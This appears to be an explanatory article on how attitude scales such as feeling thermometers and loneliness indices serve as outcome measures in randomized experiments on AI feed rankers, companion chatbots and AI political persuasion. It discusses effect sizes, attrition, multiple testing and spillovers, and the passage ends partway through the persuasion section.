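# Survey attitude scales as outcome measures in field experiments on deployed AI

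## Attitude scales and how AI experiments use them

An attitude scale is one or more survey questions whose answers researchers convert into a number representing how a person feels about a group, a policy or another person. Political scientists and psychologists have used such scales for decades. More recently, researchers have used them to study how AI systems affect the people who use them. In these experiments, researchers change a social media feed or a chatbot for a random half of the participants, leave it alone for the rest, and then ask everyone the scale's questions. The score is the experiment's endpoint, or outcome measure, which researchers compare between the two groups to decide whether the change had an effect.

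The typical effect in these experiments is small. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to move hostile political posts lower in people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. After a week, those people rated supporters of the opposing party about two degrees warmer, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a comparison group did. It is unclear what this difference shows about an AI system's effect on society. It could mean fewer broken friendships and a calmer election, or some people may have moved a slider a little to the right without changing how they lived.

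### The instruments

The slider in that experiment was a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate how warmly they feel toward a group or individual, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The question first appeared in 1964 in what is now the American National Election Studies (ANES), a series of voter surveys that began at the University of Michigan in 1948, according to Brown's short history of the project. In their obituary *Aage Clausen*, Baum, Weisberg and Slotnick (2011) credit the invention to Clausen, a political scientist who worked on the Michigan surveys.

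The codebook entry *VAR CF0201 DEMOCRATS THERMOMETER* contains the original script. The interviewer showed a card with something like a thermometer and explained that people who felt favorable toward a group should score it between 50 and 100 degrees, and those who felt unfavorable should score it between 0 and 50. People who knew little about the group, or felt neither warm nor cold toward it, were to pick 50. At first people rated only groups, such as Democrats. They began rating presidential candidates in 1968. In the later script for politicians, in ANES's *Feeling Thermometers*, the interviewer skips any name the person does not recognize.

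Studies of party feeling usually ask people to rate their warmth toward both parties. Subtracting the rating for the other party from the rating for their own measures affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing side relative to one's own. Someone who gives their own party 80 degrees and the other 30 scores 50. American partisans averaged 47.5 before the experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026).

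For agree/disagree items, the researcher writes a statement and people choose an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." Kuzushima, in *10 Things to Know About Indices*, quotes one from a study of economic values: "economic positions are legitimate reflections of people's achievements." Researchers code the answers as whole numbers. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, scored the answers of about 4,000 ChatGPT users from −2 to 2 and averaged them. Averaging treats the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equal to the step from "neutral" to "agree," but Kuzushima points out that the two steps may not be equal.

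Social-distance items measure how close a relationship people would accept with a member of some group. In a common version, respondents say how upset they would be if their son or daughter married a supporter of the other party. This question is about an imagined situation in the respondent's own life, while the thermometer is about a general feeling toward millions of strangers, and the same person can answer the two quite differently.

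Many scales are indices, which average several items meant to measure the same feeling. Suppose that a person's answer to any one question about loneliness equals their true loneliness plus a random error with variance σ². If the errors on different questions are unrelated, averaging two questions reduces the error variance to σ²/2, and averaging eight reduces it to σ²/8. This makes a real difference between groups easier to detect, but the average doesn't show which items changed.

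On the version of the eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale that UCLA distributes, for example, people mark how often statements such as "I feel left out" describe them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Higher ratings on two of the statements, including "I am an outgoing person," indicate less loneliness, so the researcher reverses their scores. Someone who answers "sometimes" to everything gets 3 points on each of six items and 2 on each of the two reversed ones, for a total of 22 and an average of 2.75 per item.

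### The vocabulary of the experiments

Random assignment means that chance decides who gets the treatment. In the X experiment, for example, participants installed a browser extension, and a random draw determined whether it rearranged their feeds. Because only chance determines who is in each group, researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to the treatment if it is too large to be explained by chance.

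In a survey experiment, treatment and measurement both happen inside a survey, usually with paid participants. In the study by Kim and colleagues, for instance, people filled in questionnaires before and after chatting with a bot. In a field experiment, the treatment reaches people during their ordinary activity, for example when an experiment reorders the posts in their own X feed. The distinction is not sharp in practice. Piccardi and colleagues also recruited through survey companies, and they instructed participants to open X every day, and only in a web browser.

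To compare effects across scales with different ranges, researchers use the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in a sample. If the average rating of a party is 55 degrees and about two-thirds of people answer between 30 and 80, the SD is roughly 25. Weisberg and Miller's *Evaluation of the Feeling Thermometer* reports similar SDs for ratings of both major American parties, about 25 degrees in a 1979 pilot survey and about 20 in a survey a few months earlier that used a different card.

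At an SD of 25 degrees, a shift of 2 degrees is 2 / 25 = 0.08 SD. (At 20 degrees it would be 0.10.) If the answers followed a bell curve and someone drew one person at random from each group, the treated person would be the warmer of the two about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Piccardi and colleagues compared their shift with the long rise in party hostility in the United States and put it at about three years' worth. Both descriptions are arithmetically fair, but the first makes the effect seem much smaller than the second, so neither should be trusted on its own. We also can't tell from an average how the change was distributed. Everyone may have warmed by 2 degrees, or one person in ten by 20.

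Assigning a treatment does not guarantee that people receive it. *10 Things to Know About Measurement in Experiments*, a guide from the governance research network EGAP, gives the example of canvassers who take information about a politician to randomly chosen households. At some of them, nobody is home. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference in outcomes between households assigned a visit and those assigned none, whether or not anyone answered the door. The complier effect is the average effect on households that heard the information because of their assignment.

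Suppose the households assigned a visit end up 2 degrees warmer toward the politician on average, and 40 percent of them opened the door. If the visit has no effect on households that didn't open the door, and nobody in the comparison group was canvassed, then the whole effect comes from that 40 percent and the complier effect is 2 / 0.4 = 5 degrees. The same distinction applies to AI products. A company deciding whether to offer a chatbot to all its customers needs the intention-to-treat effect, since many will ignore the offer. A customer who intends to use the chatbot has more reason to look at the complier effect.

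Researchers preregister a study by publicly recording, before they see the data, which outcomes and analyses they will report. Piccardi and colleagues, for instance, committed in advance to at least 1,100 participants. Preregistration matters a good deal for attitude scales because a team with a dozen questions can average them in many ways and, without a prior commitment, could report whichever average showed the largest effect.

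### The AI systems under test

Social media companies use software to choose the order of posts, largely according to what will keep users clicking and replying. Language models make it possible to rank posts by what they mean. In the X experiment, the model counted how many of eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence, each political post expressed. In one arm of the study, the researchers moved posts with four or more kinds down the feed, and in a parallel arm they added more such posts. They had no access to X's full stock of posts, so the browser extension rearranged each feed as it loaded. They therefore tested their own ranking system on top of X's.

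In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people now use language models and other generative AI tools. Most use them for practical tasks, but some use them for company, which raises concerns more about loneliness and dependence than about politics. When Phang and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users in November 2024, only a minority considered it a friend, though the heaviest users of its voice mode were slightly more likely to do so than others. Hedrih also describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people tended to turn to chatbots for companionship, and this use seemed to make them lonelier. Because it is hard to separate these two effects by observation alone, there is a case for randomized experiments.

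AI tools are also used in political discussion, where most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Kim and colleagues had 1,983 American adults describe their position on an issue and then discuss it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomized the bot's party and its opinion independently. People who met an agreeing bot from the other party were 5.3 degrees less polarized afterward than those who met an agreeing bot from their own party, though the difference had faded a month later. A disagreeing bot from their own party reduced polarization by 3.1 degrees, mostly because people felt less warmly toward their own party. On the subtraction measure this counts as progress, though it is far from obvious that it should. The researchers present the chatbot as a tool for separating the effects of party and opinion, which is difficult with human partners, and do not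 claim that it is a remedy for polarization.

### An example outside politics: chatbots and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest randomized trials of chatbot use so far, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers gave each participant a ChatGPT account that worked in text, in a neutral voice or in a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. Participants used the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, starting from emailed prompts, and earned $100 for finishing. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses. They enrolled 2,539 people and ended with 981. Attrition, the loss of participants before a study's final measurement, was above 60 percent, and those who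 remained were probably more diligent than most ChatGPT users.

All four endpoints came from the participants' own reports:

| What the scale measures | Range | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | The eight-item UCLA scale |
| Socialization | 0–5 | Six items on contact with family and friends |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | Items on craving, reworded from people to chatbots |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | Items on excessive or compulsive use of ChatGPT |

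Participants began with an average loneliness score of 2.22 and an SD of 0.77. An effect of 0.08 SD, the size of the two-degree shift, would be about 0.06 points on this scale. The average would change by that much if half the participants each changed one of their eight answers by one step, such as from "sometimes" to "rarely."

The trial found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four endpoints. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes regardless of group, but usage was not randomly assigned, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. A larger limitation, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge, is that every group had a chatbot. The trial can therefore compare a neutral voice with an expressive one, but it cannot show whether a month of ChatGPT leaves people lonelier than a month without it. If all nine groups had become lonelier by the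 same amount over the holidays, comparing them would not have revealed the change.

Two later trials filled that gap on a smaller scale. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika, a companion app, or played word games, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Researchers in British Columbia had 296 new university students text a fellow student, chat with a supportive bot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the bot did no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). These results are evidence against large effects in either direction from a few weeks' use. But trials of this size could easily miss an effect of 0.08 SD, which might still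 matter across a billion users.

### Why researchers ask people at all

Surveys are an indirect way to study society, and researchers use them partly because they have nothing better. EGAP classes attitudes as latent outcomes, which researchers cannot observe and have to infer from what people say or do. Often researchers cannot observe the relevant behavior either. Ballots are secret, so American voter records show whether a person voted but not for whom. Social media companies know what their users read and share, but they seldom let outsiders see it. Piccardi and colleagues list limited collaboration between platforms and researchers among the reasons earlier studies of feeds gave mixed results.

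A company that studies its own product has more data than outside researchers do. Phang and colleagues, several of them OpenAI staff, could match survey answers to usage records and run automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. They wanted those records because self-reports may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do.

The guide from EGAP has a compact way to express what can go wrong with an answer. It splits the recorded score Y into three parts:

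Y = ν + δ + κ

Here ν is the true attitude, δ is random error unrelated to the treatment, and κ is error that differs between the groups. Random error averages out, although it makes small effects harder to find. If people with a rearranged feed guess the purpose of the study and answer to please the researchers, the measured difference will be the true change in attitude plus the difference in κ, and recruiting more people will not remove that error. Even a perfect measurement of ν measures a feeling, and linking that feeling to elections, friendships or violence takes a further argument.

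Researchers hold three views of this evidence. Some consider attitude scales sound outcome measures, because hostility between groups is itself a social harm and a randomized experiment can show what raises or lowers it. Others accept the scales but argue that the studies overstate what AI does in ordinary use, because the participants are paid and the conversations are prescribed. A third group considers attitudes poor proxies for behavior, so that a warmer rating is weak evidence about how anyone will vote or treat a neighbor.

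## The case for attitude scales: experiments on social media feeds

If hostility between citizens is a harm in itself, an attitude scale measures that harm directly. Someone who despises half the country, and suspects that half of despising them back, already lives in a worse society than someone who merely disagrees with half the country. Painkiller trials use the same logic. Patients rate their pain from 0 to 10, and a lower rating counts as a benefit whether or not it predicts anything else.

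Few researchers rely solely on the argument that hostility matters in itself. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) treat disagreement as a normal part of democracy and hostility as the problem, but they also cite research linking hostility to political intolerance, lower social trust and weaker support for democratic norms. They acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence for a link to undemocratic norms or political violence. Much of the appeal of the argument that hostility matters in itself is that it does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

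Researchers have used the thermometer in American surveys for six decades, so a team can compare its result with the long-run trend and with any other experiment that asked the same question. Stray and colleagues put the trend at an increase in polarization of about 0.6 degrees a year. The team also doesn't need the platform's permission to ask the question, as it would to use the platform's records of how often users block each other.

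### One week on X

The reranking experiment on X appeared in *Science* in November 2025, a year after the preprint, as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. The experiment ran in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. Of the 1,662 people who qualified, 1,256 finished.

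For the first three of the ten days, the browser extension did not change anyone's feed. For the next seven, whenever a treated participant opened the "For You" page, the extension intercepted the posts from X and sent them to the researchers' server. There the language model checked each political post for the eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content: partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance, opposition to bipartisanship, biased evaluation of politicized facts, and support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates or partisan violence. This added about three seconds to the first loading of the page. The comparison groups had the same delay, so a slower page cannot explain any difference between the groups.

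Each of the two parallel experiments had its own comparison group. In the demotion experiment, with 727 people, participants could still find the hostile posts by scrolling further. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they didn't remove any posts because doing so could raise concerns about censorship. The other experiment, with 529 people, added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics and came from other participants' feeds. Hostile posts had made up about a tenth of what people saw. Relative to the comparison groups, demotion cut that exposure by 91 percent and insertion raised it by 23 percent.

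In the preprint by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true effect. In the published version, both shifts were also more than 2 degrees.

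Each interval comes close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. But the two experiments had different participants and different comparison groups. If neither treatment had any effect, the chance of both results being at least this far from zero in the predicted direction would be about 3 in 10,000. The shifts were also similar for Democrats and Republicans.

If coldness rose in proportion to exposure, a 23 percent increase in hostile posts should have had about a quarter of the effect of a 91 percent cut, or roughly half a degree. The measured effect was almost five times that. The interval includes half a degree, so the difference could be due to chance, or adding a few hostile posts may worsen feelings more than removing many improves them.

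The researchers also placed short surveys in the feed itself, at equivalent positions for treated and untreated participants. These surveys showed a warming of 3.24 degrees and a cooling of 2.56 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. By the final survey, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in emotions, but the difference in warmth remained. This is some evidence that the thermometer measures more than a passing mood. The evidence is weaker because the final survey switched to a five-point scale for emotions, which may have been too coarse to detect a small change.

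The experiment illustrates why researchers like the thermometer for small effects. If it had compared only the final ratings of two groups of 360 people, with an SD of 25 degrees, the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between the groups) would have been 25 × √(2/360), or about 1.9 degrees. A 2-degree effect would have been hard to distinguish from chance. The interval in the preprint implies a standard error of about 1.0. Most of the improvement probably comes from asking everyone the same question before the experiment. People's ratings of a party are fairly stable, so adjusting for their earlier answers removes much of the variation between people.

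Effects on behavior were harder to detect. In the demotion experiment, the reshare rate was 0.46 percent among treated participants and 0.74 percent in the comparison group. Although the treated group's rate was more than a third lower, the difference was not statistically significant. A study with reshares as its endpoint would have needed to be much larger.

The preprint reports no significant change in any measure of engagement, including time spent on X. For the published version, The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on the platform and liked slightly fewer posts. One would expect such a drop from *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and both time spent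 and advertising impressions fell.

### Six months on three platforms

Stray and colleagues applied the browser-extension method more widely, testing five ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. They chose three of the rankers through a competition with expert judges and added two that used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded those two arms. Four rankers were meant to reduce polarization, and the fifth, Add News, was meant mainly to increase knowledge of current events.

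Some of the rankers only reordered posts already in the feed, and others added new ones. Challenging Stereotypes, for instance, looked for posts that would surprise partisans, such as one reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Polarization index (SD) | Reported experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
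| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones a language model expects both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 news outlets, up to 15 percent of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
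| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

*Asterisks mark results with p below 0.05, meaning that a treatment with no effect would produce a difference this large less than 5 percent of the time.*

Working independently of the platforms was expensive. The team screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, most of it on finding participants rather than paying them for surveys. About 17,000 people installed the extension, and the main sample is the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week. They used it between September 2024 and February 2025, though the rankers started on different dates in September and October.

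In three main surveys, the researchers collected 16,823 responses at sign-up, 5,700 in the week before the November election and 3,739 in the days before the January inauguration. They had hoped that up to 80 percent of their recruits, or about 12,000 people, would still be answering at the end. Treated and untreated participants dropped out at about the same rate, which protects the comparison between them, but far fewer than the experiment's 9,386 users described their feelings after the treatment.

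Stray and colleagues estimated the effects by calculating how much treated people's answers had changed since sign-up and subtracting the change among untreated people over the same months. The election changed everyone's feelings, and the subtraction removes any change the two groups shared. The polarization index combined the gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties with a similar gap in how comfortable they were having friends from each party.

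In the preregistered analysis, which pooled the five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 SD. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.48 degrees, as participants warmed slightly to the other party and cooled slightly toward their own. The change in the index is statistically significant, but the narrowing of the gap is not significant at the 5 percent level. Its standard error is 0.79 degrees, which gives a 95 percent interval from a narrowing of about 3.0 degrees to a widening of about 0.1. The paper's abstract gives the narrowing, rounded to 1.5 degrees, right after the p-value for the index, so a quick reader could easily take both results as significant.

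Three of the team's ten preregistered primary outcomes changed: the polarization index, people's reported experience of the platforms, and time spent on them. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The researchers say they don't know why. They found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about the other side's support for it. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

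Testing ten outcomes gives ten chances of a false positive. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005 for each. The polarization result, at around 0.02, would fail, while the small decline in how people rated their experience of their feeds would pass. It seems fair to give polarization more weight than an arbitrary one of the ten outcomes, because most of the rankers were meant to reduce it, but the decline in reported experience is still the experiment's best-supported survey result.

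Reported experience is also a problem for the argument that feelings matter in themselves. The index was based on whether people said they had recently learned something useful on each site, made a meaningful connection, had a bad experience or seen something bad for the world. Anyone who counts a warmer rating of the other party as a benefit in itself must also count a worse experience as a harm. In standard deviations, experience worsened by more than warmth improved. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the newsletter post that announced the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's results, suggests that news about the other side may be "just kind of a downer." The two effects need not be equally important, but the scales don't measure how much weight each should get.

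All five rankers lowered the index, which the researchers take to suggest that many kinds of intervention might work. This is weaker evidence than five successes in five separate experiments, because all five arms share one comparison group. If that group became slightly more hostile by chance, every ranker would appear to lower the index. The team also says it had too few participants to tell the rankers apart, so the asterisks in the table don't show that Add News works and Diverse Approval doesn't.

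### Experiments that did not move the scale

Before either of these experiments, the largest randomized evidence on feeds came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 election. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), the researchers cut by about a third the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight preregistered attitude measures, including affective polarization, detectably changed. Other teams in the collaboration replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, removed reshared posts from the feed, or removed political advertising. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes affected polarization either.

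These results are hard to dismiss because the researchers had Meta's help and could change the real product for large numbers of people. A possible objection is that they mostly took things away from people whose habits the algorithm had already shaped. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, designed an experiment that could test this objection. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and a quarter had not, so the team could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

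Switching the algorithm on moved people's political opinions to the right, by 0.12 SD (interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of views on policy and current events. People gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, were more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and viewed Ukraine's president less favorably. Switching it off changed none of these views, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them and seeing their posts after returning to a chronological feed. If so, the Meta experiments could have found no effect from turning the algorithm off even if turning it on years earlier had a large effect.

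Gauthier and colleagues measured hostility by combining party identification with the gap between the two party thermometers. This measure moved by −0.004 SD when people switched the algorithm on and by +0.002 SD when they switched it off. Lingering habits could hide an effect of switching it off, but they can't explain why switching it on also showed almost no effect.

Opinions moved while thermometer ratings did not, which gives evidence both for and against the scale. A defender can point out that the ratings don't shift every time someone alters a feed, so a shift in other experiments means something. But a team that had used only the thermometer would have wrongly reported that X's algorithm had no political effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship and feelings toward parties are too rigid to change much over a few weeks, which would weaken the case for a measure valued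 for detecting small changes.

### Whether the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from differences in what each team changed. In the Meta experiments and on X in 2023, researchers changed where posts came from or whether an algorithm sorted them. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much partisan hostility people saw. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts were about 3 percentage points more common in X's algorithmic feed than in its other feed, and liberal posts about 1 point more common. Much of the remaining difference was that the algorithmic feed had more entertainment and less news. There is little reason to expect that difference to have the same effect on party feeling as removing nine-tenths of the hostile political posts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge post gives essentially this explanation for the Meta results.

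This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't fit every result. Nyhan and colleagues' intervention also reduced uncivil language, yet hostility did not change. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that tweets selected by Twitter's engagement algorithm made readers feel worse about the opposing side than tweets from a chronological feed did, by 0.17 SD. If the algorithm's selections have this effect, seven weeks of them should produce some change on a feeling thermometer. Perhaps the reactions fade before they add up, or perhaps a reader's response to a particular tweet is separate from their general view of the opposing side.

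The null results also differ in what they rule out. From the estimates and p-values that Gauthier and colleagues report, one can work out that their intervals for hostility and partisanship extend roughly 0.03 SD on either side of zero. A shift of 2 degrees, or about 0.08 SD, would have stood out clearly. A shift of 0.027 SD, the size of the effect in the six-month experiment, could have been there without anyone noticing. So the X algorithm probably doesn't do to party feeling what a week of demoting hostile posts does, but these data can't separate a zero effect from a very small one. (The comparison is rough, because their measure mixes party identification with warmth.)

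A direct test would put the competing treatments into a single experiment. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* comes close. According to a summary of the paper, the researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, to eight weeks of an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a redesigned feed that gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the redesign reduced the amplification of toxic political posts without making the platform less pleasant to use. That result concerns what people saw, so it leaves open whether they came to feel differently about each other.

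### Whether the findings are replicating

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree shift with those in other experiments that moved the scale: 2.1 degrees on X and 0.96 degrees in Levy's 2021 field experiment, *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, in which Facebook users subscribed to news outlets from the other political side. They suggest in the paper that this line of research "may be producing replicable results," and the newsletter post describes "the beginning of a replicable paradigm."

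This argument has some merit. Three teams used three different methods, and all found small effects in the same direction. If the X result had been a fluke, a much longer experiment on more platforms would probably have found an effect near zero, but its preregistered index changed.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth toward the opposing party alone, while the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between warmth toward the two parties. About half of the 1.5 degrees seems to have come from people cooling toward their own party. The warming toward the other party in the six-month experiment was probably nearer 0.7 degrees, about a third of the figure from X, and it wasn't statistically significant on its own.

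The smaller effect in the six-month experiment is not surprising, because participants received little of the treatment. Participants in the X experiment had the site open in front of them for an average of 44 minutes a day. In the six-month experiment, active time on the three sites combined averaged about 8.5 minutes a day, because the extension worked only in a desktop browser and most people use social media on their phones. A fifth of the exposure produced a third of the warming, which could mean that each minute had a larger effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

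In-feed surveys gave the clearest thermometer result in the X experiment, but Stray and colleagues detected no effect when they put similar questions into feeds. Their test had little power because they received only 2,721 answers about the other party over the whole period, whereas each participant in the X experiment answered about 13 such questions in ten days. When they excluded everyone who had used X before the treatment began, the fall in the polarization index shrank to 0.015 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of what has replicated so far may therefore be specific to X.

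The teams also overlap, since Martin Saveski and Michael Bernstein are authors of both papers. A replication is more convincing when it comes from people with no stake in the original, though the overlap is no reason to distrust the results. A replication would also use the original treatment, which the six-month experiment did not. However, the ranker most like the one on X, which moved insults and outrage down the feed and constructive posts up, had one of the two significant effects. On balance, these experiments make it more likely than not that reducing hostile content on X warms party feeling a little, but they are much weaker evidence about feeds in general.

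### Small effects that reach everyone

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that an effect of 0.027 SD is tiny, but they argue that its size should be multiplied by its reach. In a meta-analysis they cite, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) found that attempts to reduce partisan hostility shifted the thermometer by an average of 5.4 degrees. Most of those attempts were one-off treatments that someone has to deliver to each person, and repeat if the effect fades. A platform, by contrast, can change its ranking for all its users at once and leave the change running.

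Suppose a program of guided conversations reaches 10,000 people and warms each by 5.4 degrees, for a total of 54,000 person-degrees. A ranking change that moves 100 million users by 1.5 degrees each produces 150 million person-degrees, nearly 3,000 times as much. Public health officials reason this way about salt in bread, where a reduction too small for anyone to taste can be worthwhile across a country.

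Small cuts in salt intake matter because they prevent heart attacks. If warmth is instead supposed to matter in itself, then adding up degrees assumes that 1.5 degrees for each of 100 million people is worth as much as 50 degrees for each of 3 million. It is far from clear that people benefit from a change in their feelings that they wouldn't notice. The argument from scale is much stronger when small shifts in warmth prevent something else, such as broken friendships or political violence, but then the thermometer is a proxy for that outcome.

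Stray and colleagues also expect a real rollout to have a larger effect than their experiment, partly because it would reach phones. People who became less hostile would also share less hostile material, which would improve their friends' feeds. Journalists, politicians and other creators would write differently if hostile posts stopped attracting an audience, and the researchers think this could matter even more than the change in sharing.

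None of this can show up in an experiment that randomizes individuals. Write Y(d, p) for a person's average warmth toward the other party, where d is 1 if that person has the new feed and 0 if not, and p is the share of all users who have it. The experiment covers a minuscule share of users, so it estimates

Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0).

A platform that switches everyone over wants to know

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)].

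The last bracket is the effect on a person who already has the new feed when everyone else gets it too. It includes all the changes in what friends share and what creators post. The experiment provides no information about this effect because participants read posts by writers who were still competing for attention under the old feed's rules.

Stray and colleagues cite related research to argue that the missing term is positive, and they may well be right. But creators could learn to express contempt in ways that a classifier doesn't flag, as spammers did with email filters, and people who find the new feed less rewarding could argue on another site instead. Adding more participants to the experiment would not supply the missing term.

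To estimate how a feed change affects connected users as a group, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole groups, such as everyone in a city or an online community, and compare them with other groups. A platform could run such an experiment fairly easily, but an outside team could hardly persuade an entire city to install a browser extension. Independence from the platforms is a large part of the case for these methods, but it makes the effect that matters most to the argument from scale hard to measure. Members of the Ranking Challenge team are now building open-source ranking tools for Bluesky, where users can choose their own feeds. These tools would bring the rankers to phones and to groups of friends, though the people who seek out a friendlier feed are unlikely to be those who need it most.

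## The case that paid conversations overstate AI's effect in ordinary use

A feed algorithm affects anyone who opens the app. With a chatbot, users mostly have to bring up a subject themselves, and in most experiments on political persuasion they do so because researchers pay them. Critics of these experiments doubt that the conversations would have happened without the payment, though they can accept that attitude scales are sound and that random assignment makes the comparison fair.

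If a persuasive conversation moves the people who have it by e points, and a share p of all users have one, the average effect across users is p × e, assuming it affects no one else. A survey experiment sets p to 1 and estimates e. If e is 10 points but only one user in fifty has such a conversation, the average shift is 0.2 points. The estimate of e may also be too high, because people who have agreed to do a task probably read more carefully than people using AI for everyday tasks. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is much harder.

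### Large shifts in survey experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what are probably the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. On average, the conversation moved them 9.4 points further toward the model's side than a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, the average was 15.2 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points overall.

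The participants were crowd-workers who earned their fixed fee after two exchanges. They averaged seven exchanges over about nine minutes, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues take as a sign of engagement. That seems right, but it shows only that people who start a political conversation with a chatbot are often willing to continue it.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on candidates before the 2024 US presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favored candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris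 in about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in later experiments in Canada and Poland, and reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Voters had spent years forming views of Trump, but few had done so for that measure.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The outcome measure was the average of three agreement ratings from 0 to 100. The comparison group had chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

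| Persuader | Shift toward the argued side (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13.9 |

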